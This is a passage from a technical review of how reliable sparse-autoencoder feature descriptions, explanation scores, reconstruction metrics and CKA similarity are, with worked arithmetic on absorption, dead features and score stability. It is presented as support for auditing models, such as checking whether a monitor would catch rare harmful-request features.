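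About 6% of the features with excellent scores missed at least half of the texts they should have caught, and nearly 2% missed at least four in five. That is a small minority, but an auditor who relied on one of the 82 could not tell from its explanation score that it missed so many texts.

These results depend on whether GPT-4.1-mini wrote texts of the right kind. To check, Tian and colleagues showed human annotators several activating extracts for a feature and one other text, without saying where that text came from. They used only features with explanation scores of at least 0.9.

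| Source of the further text | Number | How annotators rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for this feature, but failed to activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one "unrelated" |
| Real text that activates this feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The generated texts that failed were nearly as good a match as real activating texts, which strongly supports the method. However, at least one annotator was also an author of the paper. Three of the eight high-scoring features with zero sensitivity may have had that result because the generated texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, leaving no context before them. Each sensitivity is based on only ten texts, so chance may also have put some features on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold.

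Some features had high sensitivity but a low explanation score, mostly because of noise in the automated scoring. Those features looked interpretable when Tian and colleagues read the features' texts.

Mean sensitivity also falls as dictionaries get larger, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found this decline in all seven types of SAE they tested, and it persisted when they adjusted for how often features were active. Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, found that mean explanation scores improve with dictionary size. A developer who looked only at explanation scores would therefore choose the larger dictionary and get features that, on average, detect their concepts less reliably. The improvement in descriptions also depends on the measure, since Puri and colleagues found lower clarity, responsiveness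 (whether texts with the concept activate the feature more strongly than others) and purity with 65,000 features than with 16,000.

### Feature absorption

One cause of low sensitivity is the way SAEs are trained. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an SAE with a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The first is the parent and the second is the child, because "short" is one of the words that start with S.

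Suppose the parent's direction, $d_S$, and the child's direction, $d_{\text{short}}$, have length 1 and are at right angles, and the model's activations for "short" are $d_S + d_{\text{short}}$. The SAE can reproduce these activations by setting both features to a strength of 1, for a total strength of 2. Alternatively, the child's direction can shift during training until it points along $d_S + d_{\text{short}}$. The child alone then reproduces the activations at a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is equally good, but the penalty on strengths is lower and only one feature is active. Training therefore favours a child that absorbs the parent's direction, which leaves the parent inactive on "short".

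The gaps in a feature's activation can look arbitrary. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a "starts with S" feature might be active on 95% of the words that start with S and miss the other 5%. The description "words starting with S" fits every text that activates the feature, so the explanation score drops only if the test includes words the feature misses.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified absorption in a study of first letters, where the right answer is known for every word. They compared SAE features with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the first letter from the model's activations. Features that seemed to track a letter varied widely in how many words they missed and how many they wrongly included, and no SAE did as well as the probe. In one case study, the child feature carried the first-letter information that affected the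 model's output while the parent was inactive. Adjusting the SAE's settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

The experiments concern spelling, but the same thing could happen to a feature that matters for safety. If a narrow feature for nerve agents absorbed a general "harmful requests" feature, the general feature would be inactive on requests about nerve agents. The model would still represent the danger, but a monitor that used only the general feature would miss it.

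Absorption fits two patterns in the sensitivity results. The first is that mean sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. Larger dictionaries have room for more child features, and Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption gets worse with size in most types of SAE. The second is that mean sensitivity is higher in SAEs that allow more active features per token, as Tian and colleagues found. These SAEs are under less pressure to switch the parent off. But absorption is probably not the whole explanation. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to keep general features intact, do best on the absorption test and still do well on it as they grow, yet their mean sensitivity also falls with size.

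### When people inspect the descriptions

In a LessWrong post on a project from late 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne directly checked descriptions of the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. They generated the descriptions with Delphi, the library that grew out of the pipeline by Paulo and colleagues. They compared each one with a human-written description and judged it on five criteria, including whether it covered most of the feature's activity, had clear boundaries and was short enough to use. Nineteen of the 50 descriptions (38%) failed.

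| Problem with the description | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow or too broad | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input, although the feature is mainly about the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates a next word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
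| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for a pattern that takes 14 |

The 38% failure rate includes three descriptions that were correct but hard to use. The other 16, or 32% of the sample, had substantive problems. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the overall failure rate is wide, from about 26% to 52%, even if the first 50 features are typical of the dictionary. Parkhamchuk and Payne also set a higher standard than most users would, because a description can fail for omitting a feature's effect on the output even if it predicts the feature's activity well.

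The average did not reveal that last kind of failure. Across 27 features, Delphi's descriptions had a mean detection score of 85.1%. Descriptions by interpretability researchers, who could test their own prompts and steer the model, averaged 58.0%. For the feature that predicts words related to applications, Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%, while the researchers' description of what the feature does scored 55%. For another feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while the human version, which added "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

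Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer has trouble applying careful descriptions, though the researchers may instead have written worse descriptions. A feature's strongest activations often look clean, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much noisier, and a description that covers them needs qualifications that the scorer handles poorly. This explanation is plausible for the examples they give, where the longer description is clearly more complete. But they are defending descriptions written to their own criteria, and they call their evidence weak.

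Parkhamchuk and Payne's post also states that Tian and colleagues found poor sensitivity in the majority of interpretable features, but the actual figure is 82 of 1,347. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because Tian and colleagues count unreliable features, while Parkhamchuk and Payne count inadequate descriptions, often of features that work consistently.

### A neuron whose meaning depends on the dataset

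A description can also be right for one dataset and wrong for another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before automated descriptions existed. They chose a neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and read the sentences from a large dataset that activated it most. These seemed to share one simple concept. The same neuron's top sentences from a second dataset suggested a different concept, and those from another dataset suggested a third. A later survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), reports that they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

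Bolukbasi and colleagues considered several causes, one of which is that each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. A neuron corresponds to a direction in that space, and the sentences farthest along it vary with the dataset. A neuron that responds to something complicated can therefore look simple within any one dataset.

An explanation score does not protect against this if the test texts come from the same dataset as the texts the explainer read. A description can score high because it predicts the neuron's activity well on that kind of text, and still fail on other kinds. A team might describe features using web pages and then use the descriptions to monitor a model that writes code or works as an agent. The team needs to know how well each description predicts its feature on the text that model handles, which a mean score from web pages does not measure. The experiment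 was on neurons, and the problem may be less common for SAE features because SAEs were meant to produce features with simpler meanings. Researchers would have to test each feature on the new kind of text to find out.

### Features that never enter the mean

Every result so far concerns features that someone could score. The *evaluated share* is the fraction of all features that were scored and included in the average. It can be small because features were sampled at random, as in SAEBench. Random sampling leaves out good and bad features alike, so the average is still a fair estimate. The share can also be small because certain kinds of features drop out, and then the average may be biased.

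The clearest example is a dead feature, which never activates. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains why such features stay dead. Training adjusts a feature when it contributes to the output. A feature that is never active produces no signal for adjusting its encoder weights, so it cannot recover unless the developer adds a special term to the training objective. A dead feature has no activating texts, so it has no description or score.

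Whether a feature looks dead depends on the length and source of the text used to test it. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. In extracts of 256 tokens, 15% of the features were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With extracts of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% were never active. With short extracts from a dataset closer to the model's training data, only 1% were never active.

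Requiring a minimum number of examples excludes many more features. In a study by van der Ben and colleagues, 264 features of an SAE for the model Apertus-8B had at least one activating text in some dataset, but only 130 had ten. The excluded features are those that rarely activate, and a feature for an unusual danger is likely to be one of them.

Dead features can even improve a dictionary's results by lowering its measured rate of absorption. The first version of SAEBench found relatively little absorption in ReLU SAEs, the oldest type. Karvonen and colleagues then improved the training method and found that ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any type. They believe the original SAEs showed less absorption because so many of their features were dead. This makes sense, since a parent feature can be absorbed only by a child feature that is active.

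Tian and colleagues applied two filters. A feature had to be active often enough to supply 15 extracts from 2 million tokens of text, and at least 90% of its extracts had to activate it again after being cut to about 20 tokens. The second filter makes the test fairer, because a feature that needs a long context would fail on short generated texts however reliable it was. But the filters removed a large share of the features, and a larger share in larger dictionaries.

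| SAEs | Features excluded |
|---|---|
| SAEBench, 4,000 to 65,000 features (average) | 35% |
| Gemma Scope, 65,000 features | 51% |
| Gemma Scope, 262,000 features | 67% |
| Gemma Scope, 1 million features | 79% |

The excluded features do worse on the test. Across 112 SAEs from SAEBench, mean sensitivity was 0.830 before the second filter and 0.983 after it, while the average number of features per SAE fell from 1,006 to 648. This implies that the excluded features had a mean sensitivity of about 0.55. It is unknown how much of their lower sensitivity is real unreliability and how much is an effect of short extracts.

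### How many failures could there be?

The exclusions limit what anyone can conclude about the whole dictionary. Call a feature a hidden failure if its explanation score is at least 0.9 and its sensitivity is at most 0.5. Let $e$ be the evaluated share and $q$ the share of evaluated features that are hidden failures. The unscored features could include no hidden failures or consist entirely of them, so the share $s$ among all features satisfies

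$$eq \;\le\; s \;\le\; eq + (1-e).$$

In the sample of 10,000 features, 82 were known hidden failures and 7,939 had no sensitivity score. The true share of hidden failures therefore lies between $82/10{,}000 = 0.8\%$ and $(82 + 7{,}939)/10{,}000 = 80.2\%$. The width of this range is $1-e$, the share of features without a score. Sampling 100,000 features would not narrow the range if the filters removed the same proportion.

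The upper end is implausible, because every unscored feature would need both an excellent description and poor sensitivity. Among the scored features, only 65% had an explanation score of 0.9 or more. Features with too few activating texts may have no explanation score at all, and then they cannot count as hidden failures. Explanation scores and sensitivity are also positively correlated, if weakly, so insensitive features should have excellent descriptions somewhat less often than others. The possible shares under different assumptions are:

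| Assumption about the 7,939 unscored features | Hidden failures among all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None is a hidden failure | 0.8% |
| The rate is the same as among scored features | 4.0% |
| 65% have excellent descriptions, and half of those are insensitive | 27% |
| 65% have excellent descriptions, and all of those are insensitive | 53% |
| All are hidden failures | 80% |

The 4.0% figure is probably too low, given how the excluded features in SAEBench performed, and the data don't rule out 10% or 20%.

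The same reasoning applies to the decline in sensitivity with dictionary size. If a fraction $e$ of the features were evaluated and their mean is $m$, the mean for all features lies between $em$ and $em + (1-e)$. For Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features, where about 49% were evaluated with a mean near 0.93, the range is 0.46 to 0.97. For those with a million features, it is 0.18 to 0.97. The second range covers nearly all of the first, so the reported means do not prove that the larger dictionaries are worse overall. The decline is probably still real, because Tian and colleagues found it with every cutoff they tried for the second filter.

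Explanation scores for the 7,939 features would narrow the range most for the effort involved, since every score below 0.9 rules out a possible hidden failure without a sensitivity test. Longer extracts would also help by allowing a fair test of features that need more context. Running more text through the model, especially text similar to its training data, would supply examples of rare features.

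A researcher could also study a small random sample of the unscored features closely. Suppose someone examined 200 of them, using as much text and context as each one needed, and found that 40 were hidden failures. The 95% confidence interval for the share of hidden failures among the unscored features would run from 15% to 26%. Combining this with the 82 known cases would put the share for the whole dictionary between about 13% and 22%, a range of about 9 percentage points instead of 79.

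## Scores for a whole dictionary or layer

Reconstruction scores and similarity measures are calculated for a whole dictionary or layer, not from scores for single features or neurons as explanation scores are. They are therefore the closest match to Robinson's literacy figures.

### Variance explained and loss recovered

Researchers often report reconstruction error as variance explained:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

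Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, and both means run over tokens. The score is 1 if the SAE reproduces the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. Loss recovered has a similar form:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\hat{x}}}{L_0 - L_x}$$

$L_x$, $L_{\hat{x}}$ and $L_0$ are the model's average next-token losses with its own activations, with the SAE's output and with zeros.

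Both scores average over tokens, so a rarely active feature has little influence on them. Variance explained also depends on the square of a feature's strength. Suppose the features are independent, their directions are at right angles, and one of them is active on a share $p$ of tokens with strength $a$. That feature contributes $p(1-p)a^2$ to the variance. If the SAE loses the feature and replaces it with its average, variance explained falls by this contribution divided by the total variance. An invented model with three features shows how unequal the contributions can be.

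| Feature | Active on | Strength | Contribution to variance | Variance explained if the SAE loses only this feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | 20% of tokens | 10 | 16 | 0.045 |
| Names of people | 5% of tokens | 4 | 0.76 | 0.955 |
| Harmful requests | 1 token in 100,000 | 4 | 0.00016 | 0.99999 |

An SAE with no trace of "harmful requests" would look almost perfect, and loss recovered would barely change. Suppose the model's loss is 2 with its own activations and 10 with those activations set to zero, and that losing the feature adds 3 to the loss on every token where it should be active. If that is one token in 100,000, the average loss would rise by only 0.00003 and loss recovered would be 0.999996, even though the predictions on those tokens would be ruined.

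A reader also cannot tell from the score how well an SAE captures each feature. An SAE that has lost "names of people" entirely can have a variance explained of 0.955, and so can one that has all three features but understates each one's variation by 21%. Someone monitoring for names could use the second SAE with a lower threshold, but could not use the first.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

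Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, and compared every true feature with the closest direction in each SAE's dictionary.

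In the more realistic version, the most common features were active about 6% of the time and the rarest about 3 times in a million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features they found were almost all common ones. This fits the arithmetic above. The rarer half of the features, 1,600 in all, supply only about 0.7% of all activations in this setup, so an SAE could miss every one of them and still explain almost as much variance.

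Dictionaries can also miss features that aren't rare. In another version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for just 3 of the 3,200 features. A dictionary of wrong directions can still rebuild the activations fairly well when so many directions share so few dimensions.

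Real features are correlated, but these artificial ones were independent. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also trained the four types of SAE, at two levels of sparsity, on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with correlated features and hierarchies of general and specific ones.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Average similarity of true features to their closest match |
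|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Variance explained was a poor guide to how well an SAE had recovered the features. At a score of 0.891, the average similarity was below 0.5, so an auditor would have been wrong to infer that most features were present. But within each level of sparsity, variance explained ranked the SAEs in the same order as average similarity, except for one near-tie, so a developer could have used it to choose well among the eight.

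### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested on real activations whether normal SAEs score better than SAEs that are partly prevented from learning. An SAE has an encoder, which sets how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In one variant they froze the encoder at random values, and in another they froze the decoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" variant, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

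The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Probing accuracy measures how well a classifier recognises a concept, such as a profession, using only the most useful feature. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter the model's answer about one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering its answers about others, such as the language people speak there.

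| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline comes close to trained SAEs on every measure. Among the baselines, the soft-frozen SAE does best on editing and the frozen decoder does best on probing. In the paper's tests across two models and several layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

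The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature, so a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still reach 0.6 with that feature, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The encoder also learns freely, and it determines when a feature is active. Explanation scores depend only on when a feature is active, so it is not very surprising that the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 on them and the trained one 0.90.

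The frozen encoder is a harder test for explanation scores, because training could adjust only the threshold at which each random pattern counts as active. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Those descriptions may well be right about when the features are active, but because the features began as random patterns, a good description is weak evidence that the model uses the concept described.

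Chanin tried two further controls on an SAE from Gemma Scope. The first had random weights throughout and the same sparsity as the original. It did clearly worse on all six benchmarks, with a mean explanation score of 0.694 against 0.790, so the standard scores can at least be used to distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one. For the second control, Chanin shuffled the decoder so that features received one another's directions. The mean explanation score stayed at 0.790, even though nearly every feature would be useless for steering. Amplifying "harmful requests" in the shuffled SAE, for example, would push the model in the direction of some unrelated feature. The score on the editing benchmark did fall, from 0.697 to 0.290.

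### How reliable the benchmark scores are

These controls are part of a wider audit of SAEBench. Chanin first ran the benchmarks five times on one SAE with 65,000 features, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the results is noise. The last column below shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, would have to be for a developer to be 95% confident that the SAEs differ.

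| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 1 feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

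Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that relies on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender when predicting profession. Researchers ablate the features most associated with that attribute and measure how much the classifier improves. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they ablate the features for one category and check whether only the classifier for that category gets worse.

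The mean explanation score is very stable, but its standard deviation of 0.004 is for the mean of 1,000 features. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, the means of random samples of 1,000 features would still have a standard deviation of only $0.13/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.004$. A large sample makes the mean stable even when some of its features score badly.

A repeatable score can also measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their benchmark scores with how well their directions matched the true features. Probing did reasonably well. With 16 features per classifier, its rank correlation with true quality was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations of features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. The correlation for TPP was −0.03 at its standard setting of 10 ablated features. For SCR it was 0.65 with 10 features and −0.64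 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse at the larger setting. Even with 10, a perfect SAE made from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The test could not include explanation scores, because artificial activations come with no text to describe.

In a third test, Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 ablated features, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. At the standard setting, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs, while TPP rose for all four. Chanin's advice against using these two metrics seems right, since the conclusion can depend on how many features are ablated and a developer has no principled way to choose that number.

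Developers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these, so Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random seeds. For nine of the 34 scores, the best variant was different for each seed. Picking the best variant at random would give this result 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores, and Chanin does not treat the count as independent evidence.

Splitting up the variation in each score gives stronger evidence. Differences between the four variants accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven scores, and the rest of the variation came from the training seed or the moment in training. For explanation scores, the variants accounted for 16%. Variance explained was among the seven, at 39%, and the four variants ranked in the same order on it for every seed. It is therefore one of the better scores for telling similar SAEs apart, although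 an auditor cannot use it to determine whether a particular rare feature is in the dictionary.

### Comparing two layers with one number

Other scores compare layers directly, without an SAE. A developer who has trained a model further might want to know how much its activations have changed. The usual tool is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing neural networks. The developer runs the same $n$ inputs through both versions and records one layer's activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, the most common version is

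$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. The entries of $X^\top Y$ measure how each neuron in one layer varies with each neuron in the other, but the sum erases which neurons matched. Rotating one layer's activations can mix every neuron with all the others, and CKA will not change at all. A CKA of 1 therefore does not mean that any single neuron still does what it did before.

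CKA also depends mostly on a few directions. The principal components of a layer are the directions along which its activations vary most, in order of their variances $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ If a researcher deletes all but the first $k$ components from a copy of the layer, the CKA between the copy and the original is

$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k} v_i^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

CKA squares the variances, so the largest ones dominate even more than they do in variance explained. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and another 99 have a variance of 1 each. Deleting the 99 removes about half of the layer's variance, but CKA is still 0.995. In the invented model with three features, losing the "harmful requests" feature would lower CKA by about 0.00000000005.

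Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tried such deletions on the last layer of BERT. They removed components, smallest first, and checked how well a simple classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews using what remained. They counted the damage as detected once a measure gave a larger difference than it gave between two copies of BERT trained from different seeds. Before any deletions, the classifier's accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

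| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

Procrustes distance rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Canonical correlation finds pairs of directions, one from each layer, that vary together. Both detected the damage earlier than CKA, though this is partly due to the threshold. Canonical correlation gives heavy weight to small components, and it scored the same layer in two copies of BERT with different random seeds as less alike than distant layers within one copy.

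CKA did better when Ding and colleagues compared layers at different depths. Its rank correlation with differences in the classifier's accuracy was 0.905, compared with 0.890 for Procrustes distance and 0.829 for canonical correlation. CKA suits broad questions like this. The 2019 paper used it on an image network eight times deeper than the basic version and found that more than half of the network was very similar to the last layer. This matched the accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer, which stopped improving less than halfway through. A developer could use such a result to choose a shallower network without knowing what any one neuron does.

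### When CKA and behaviour come apart

CKA changes too little in the deletion test, but it can also change too much. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that, with tens of thousands of inputs, moving one input's activations far enough can bring the CKA between two otherwise identical layers close to zero. The next layer's output does not change if its weights are at right angles to the direction of the move. The researchers also used optimisation to raise or lower CKA in trained networks while barely changing the networks' behaviour.

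These manipulations are deliberate, and ordinary training might rarely produce anything so extreme, but Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that found a natural case. The later layers of large image networks had seemed very similar to one another under CKA because of a few unusual inputs. A developer can check for this by removing the inputs with the largest activations and recalculating CKA.

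More recent work has focused on errors from using too few inputs. If two layers of $d$ neurons have independent random activations on $n$ inputs, their CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs and 8,192 neurons, the CKA is about 0.89, even though the layers have nothing in common. Real activations vary mainly along a few directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still makes wide networks look more alike than narrow ones.

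Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling. They repeatedly pair each input's activations in one network with a random input's activations in the other and recalculate the similarity, then count only the similarity above what shuffling usually produces. Many studies report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, they also search for the best match after each shuffle.

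They applied the correction to a well-known claim that language and vision models become more alike as they become more capable. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a different measure, which checks whether two models agree on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours. More capable models seem to agree more about which inputs are close together, but much of the overall convergence measured by CKA came from the size of the networks.

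The sampling problem may not be fully solvable within CKA. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists and proposes a related distance that has one. This distance would help researchers estimate the overall similarity of two layers from limited data, but it is still one number for the whole layer.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a reason to think the choice between whole-layer and single-neuron comparisons sometimes matters less. They prove that if two networks solve the same task, and a linear map turns one network's activations into the other's at two adjacent layers, then every neuron the task requires has a counterpart in the other network, apart from a change of scale. For example, if the task requires at least 300 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 30% of the layer's neurons match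 one to one. They also prove versions of this result for approximate matches.

But the theorem does not justify trusting a high CKA. CKA can be 0.995 when 99 of 100 components are missing, and no linear map can restore them. The guarantee also covers only the neurons a task needs. A large language model performs many tasks, and a neuron that matters for refusing dangerous requests may do nothing on the texts a developer used for the comparison.

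## When the average stays the same and individual scores change

Per-feature scores help an auditor only if each feature would score about the same on a second test. Suppose a researcher scores the descriptions of three features, then repeats the test with new texts. The first feature scores 0.9 and then 0.5, the second scores 0.5 and then 0.9, and the third scores 0.7 both times. The mean is 0.7 in both runs, but the feature with the highest score in the first run has the lowest in the second.

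### Measuring whether scores last

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the features' long-run averages, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's scores across repeated runs of the test. An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score in every run. An ICC of 0 means that a feature's score in one run gives no information about its score in the next. Estimates can be negative if the features' averages are closer together than expected by chance. In the example, all three features average exactly 0.7, so the estimate is −1, the lowest possible value for two runs.

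Someone who wants only the best features can compare the $k$ highest-scoring features from each run using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of $k$ features from a pool of $N$ have an index of about $k/(2N-k)$, so dividing the observed index by this figure gives the overlap relative to chance. With 239 features and lists of ten, random lists share 0.4 features on average. Lists with nine features in common have an index about 38 times the chance value.

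### Four ways to change the test

Van der Ben and colleagues used both measures on SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They scored roughly 250 features in most experiments, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- **Corpus.** They described and scored the same features on the Pile and C4 (two large collections of general text), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub.
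- **Draw.** They made five random selections of ten texts from the 100 that most activated each feature.
- **Explainer.** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions.
- **Wording.** They scored three paraphrases of each description alongside the original.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. In the table of ICCs below, each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
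|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, yet only 15% of the variance in scores came from lasting differences between features.

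| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.7, 1.0 | 4.3, 9.2 | 2.8, 1.7 | 3.9, 4.6 |
| Draw | 0.8, 1.0 | 2.1, 1.0 | 6.2, 4.5 | 1.7, 2.2 |
| Explainer | 12.2, 6.1 | 2.6, 6.1 | 8.6, 8.6 | 20.8, 3.8 |
| Wording | 28.2, 43.8 | 42.9, 43.8 | 9.3, 12.1 | 42.9, 30.2 |

When descriptions were reworded, about nine of the top ten features for detection stayed in the top ten. With a new draw of texts, the top ten lists for simulation shared less than one feature on average, no more than random lists would. Across corpora, the top ten lists for detection shared more than chance, with roughly two features in common on Pythia and four on Apertus.

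ICC and top-ten overlap can also disagree. On Pythia, detection scores from the two explainers had an ICC of 0.75, but only one feature appeared in both top tens. Detection scores move in steps of 0.05, so many features probably tied for a place on the list.

One Pythia feature's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 across five draws, while its detection score was 0.65 in all five. The explainer described the feature in nearly the same words each time, as algebraic equations and variable assignments, so comparing the descriptions would not have revealed the variation in simulation score.

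### Why the correlations are so low

An ICC can be low because scores change a lot or because the features barely differ. Detection has a low ICC across draws because the features barely differ. On Pythia, the standard deviation between features was only 0.05 to 0.06. Each test used ten active and ten inactive texts, so one misclassified text changes the score by 0.05. With an ICC of 0.18, a feature's scores typically vary around its own average by about 0.05, or one text. If the features' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise would give an ICC of about 0.94.

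The low figure therefore means that this test cannot rank these features, not that a feature with a detection score of 0.9 could easily fall to 0.5. The mean across draws was only about 0.62, which is not far above guessing and well below the 0.839 in Chanin's audit of SAEBench. A test that separates good descriptions from bad ones more clearly may therefore also rank features more consistently.

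Averaging over 1,000 features cancels most noise of this kind, so the mean in Chanin's audit could stay nearly the same between seeds even if individual scores were noisy. The two studies used different SAEs and scoring procedures, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Simulation scores had plenty of spread on Pythia, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35 across draws, but their mean was not stable. It ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, and mean purity ranged from 0.30 to 0.62. Van der Ben and colleagues describe means as stable across most conditions, which is true of detection and fuzzing but not of simulation and purity across draws. The ICC they used for draws falls when the mean shifts. If every feature had kept its position relative to the others, the shifts alone would have lowered the ICC for simulation to about 0.5. The actual ICC was near zero, and there was almost no evidence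 that the top tens agreed. A uniform shift would not affect that agreement, so the ranking must have changed as well.

They attribute this instability to the choice of test texts. But chance differences between texts should mostly cancel out over 239 features, leaving the means within a few hundredths of one another. The five draws also rank in the same order on both models for simulation, and likewise for purity. Something common to all features in a draw, such as the order of the test texts, probably moved the scores together. If so, the experiment overstates how much a simulation score depends on which texts a researcher picks.

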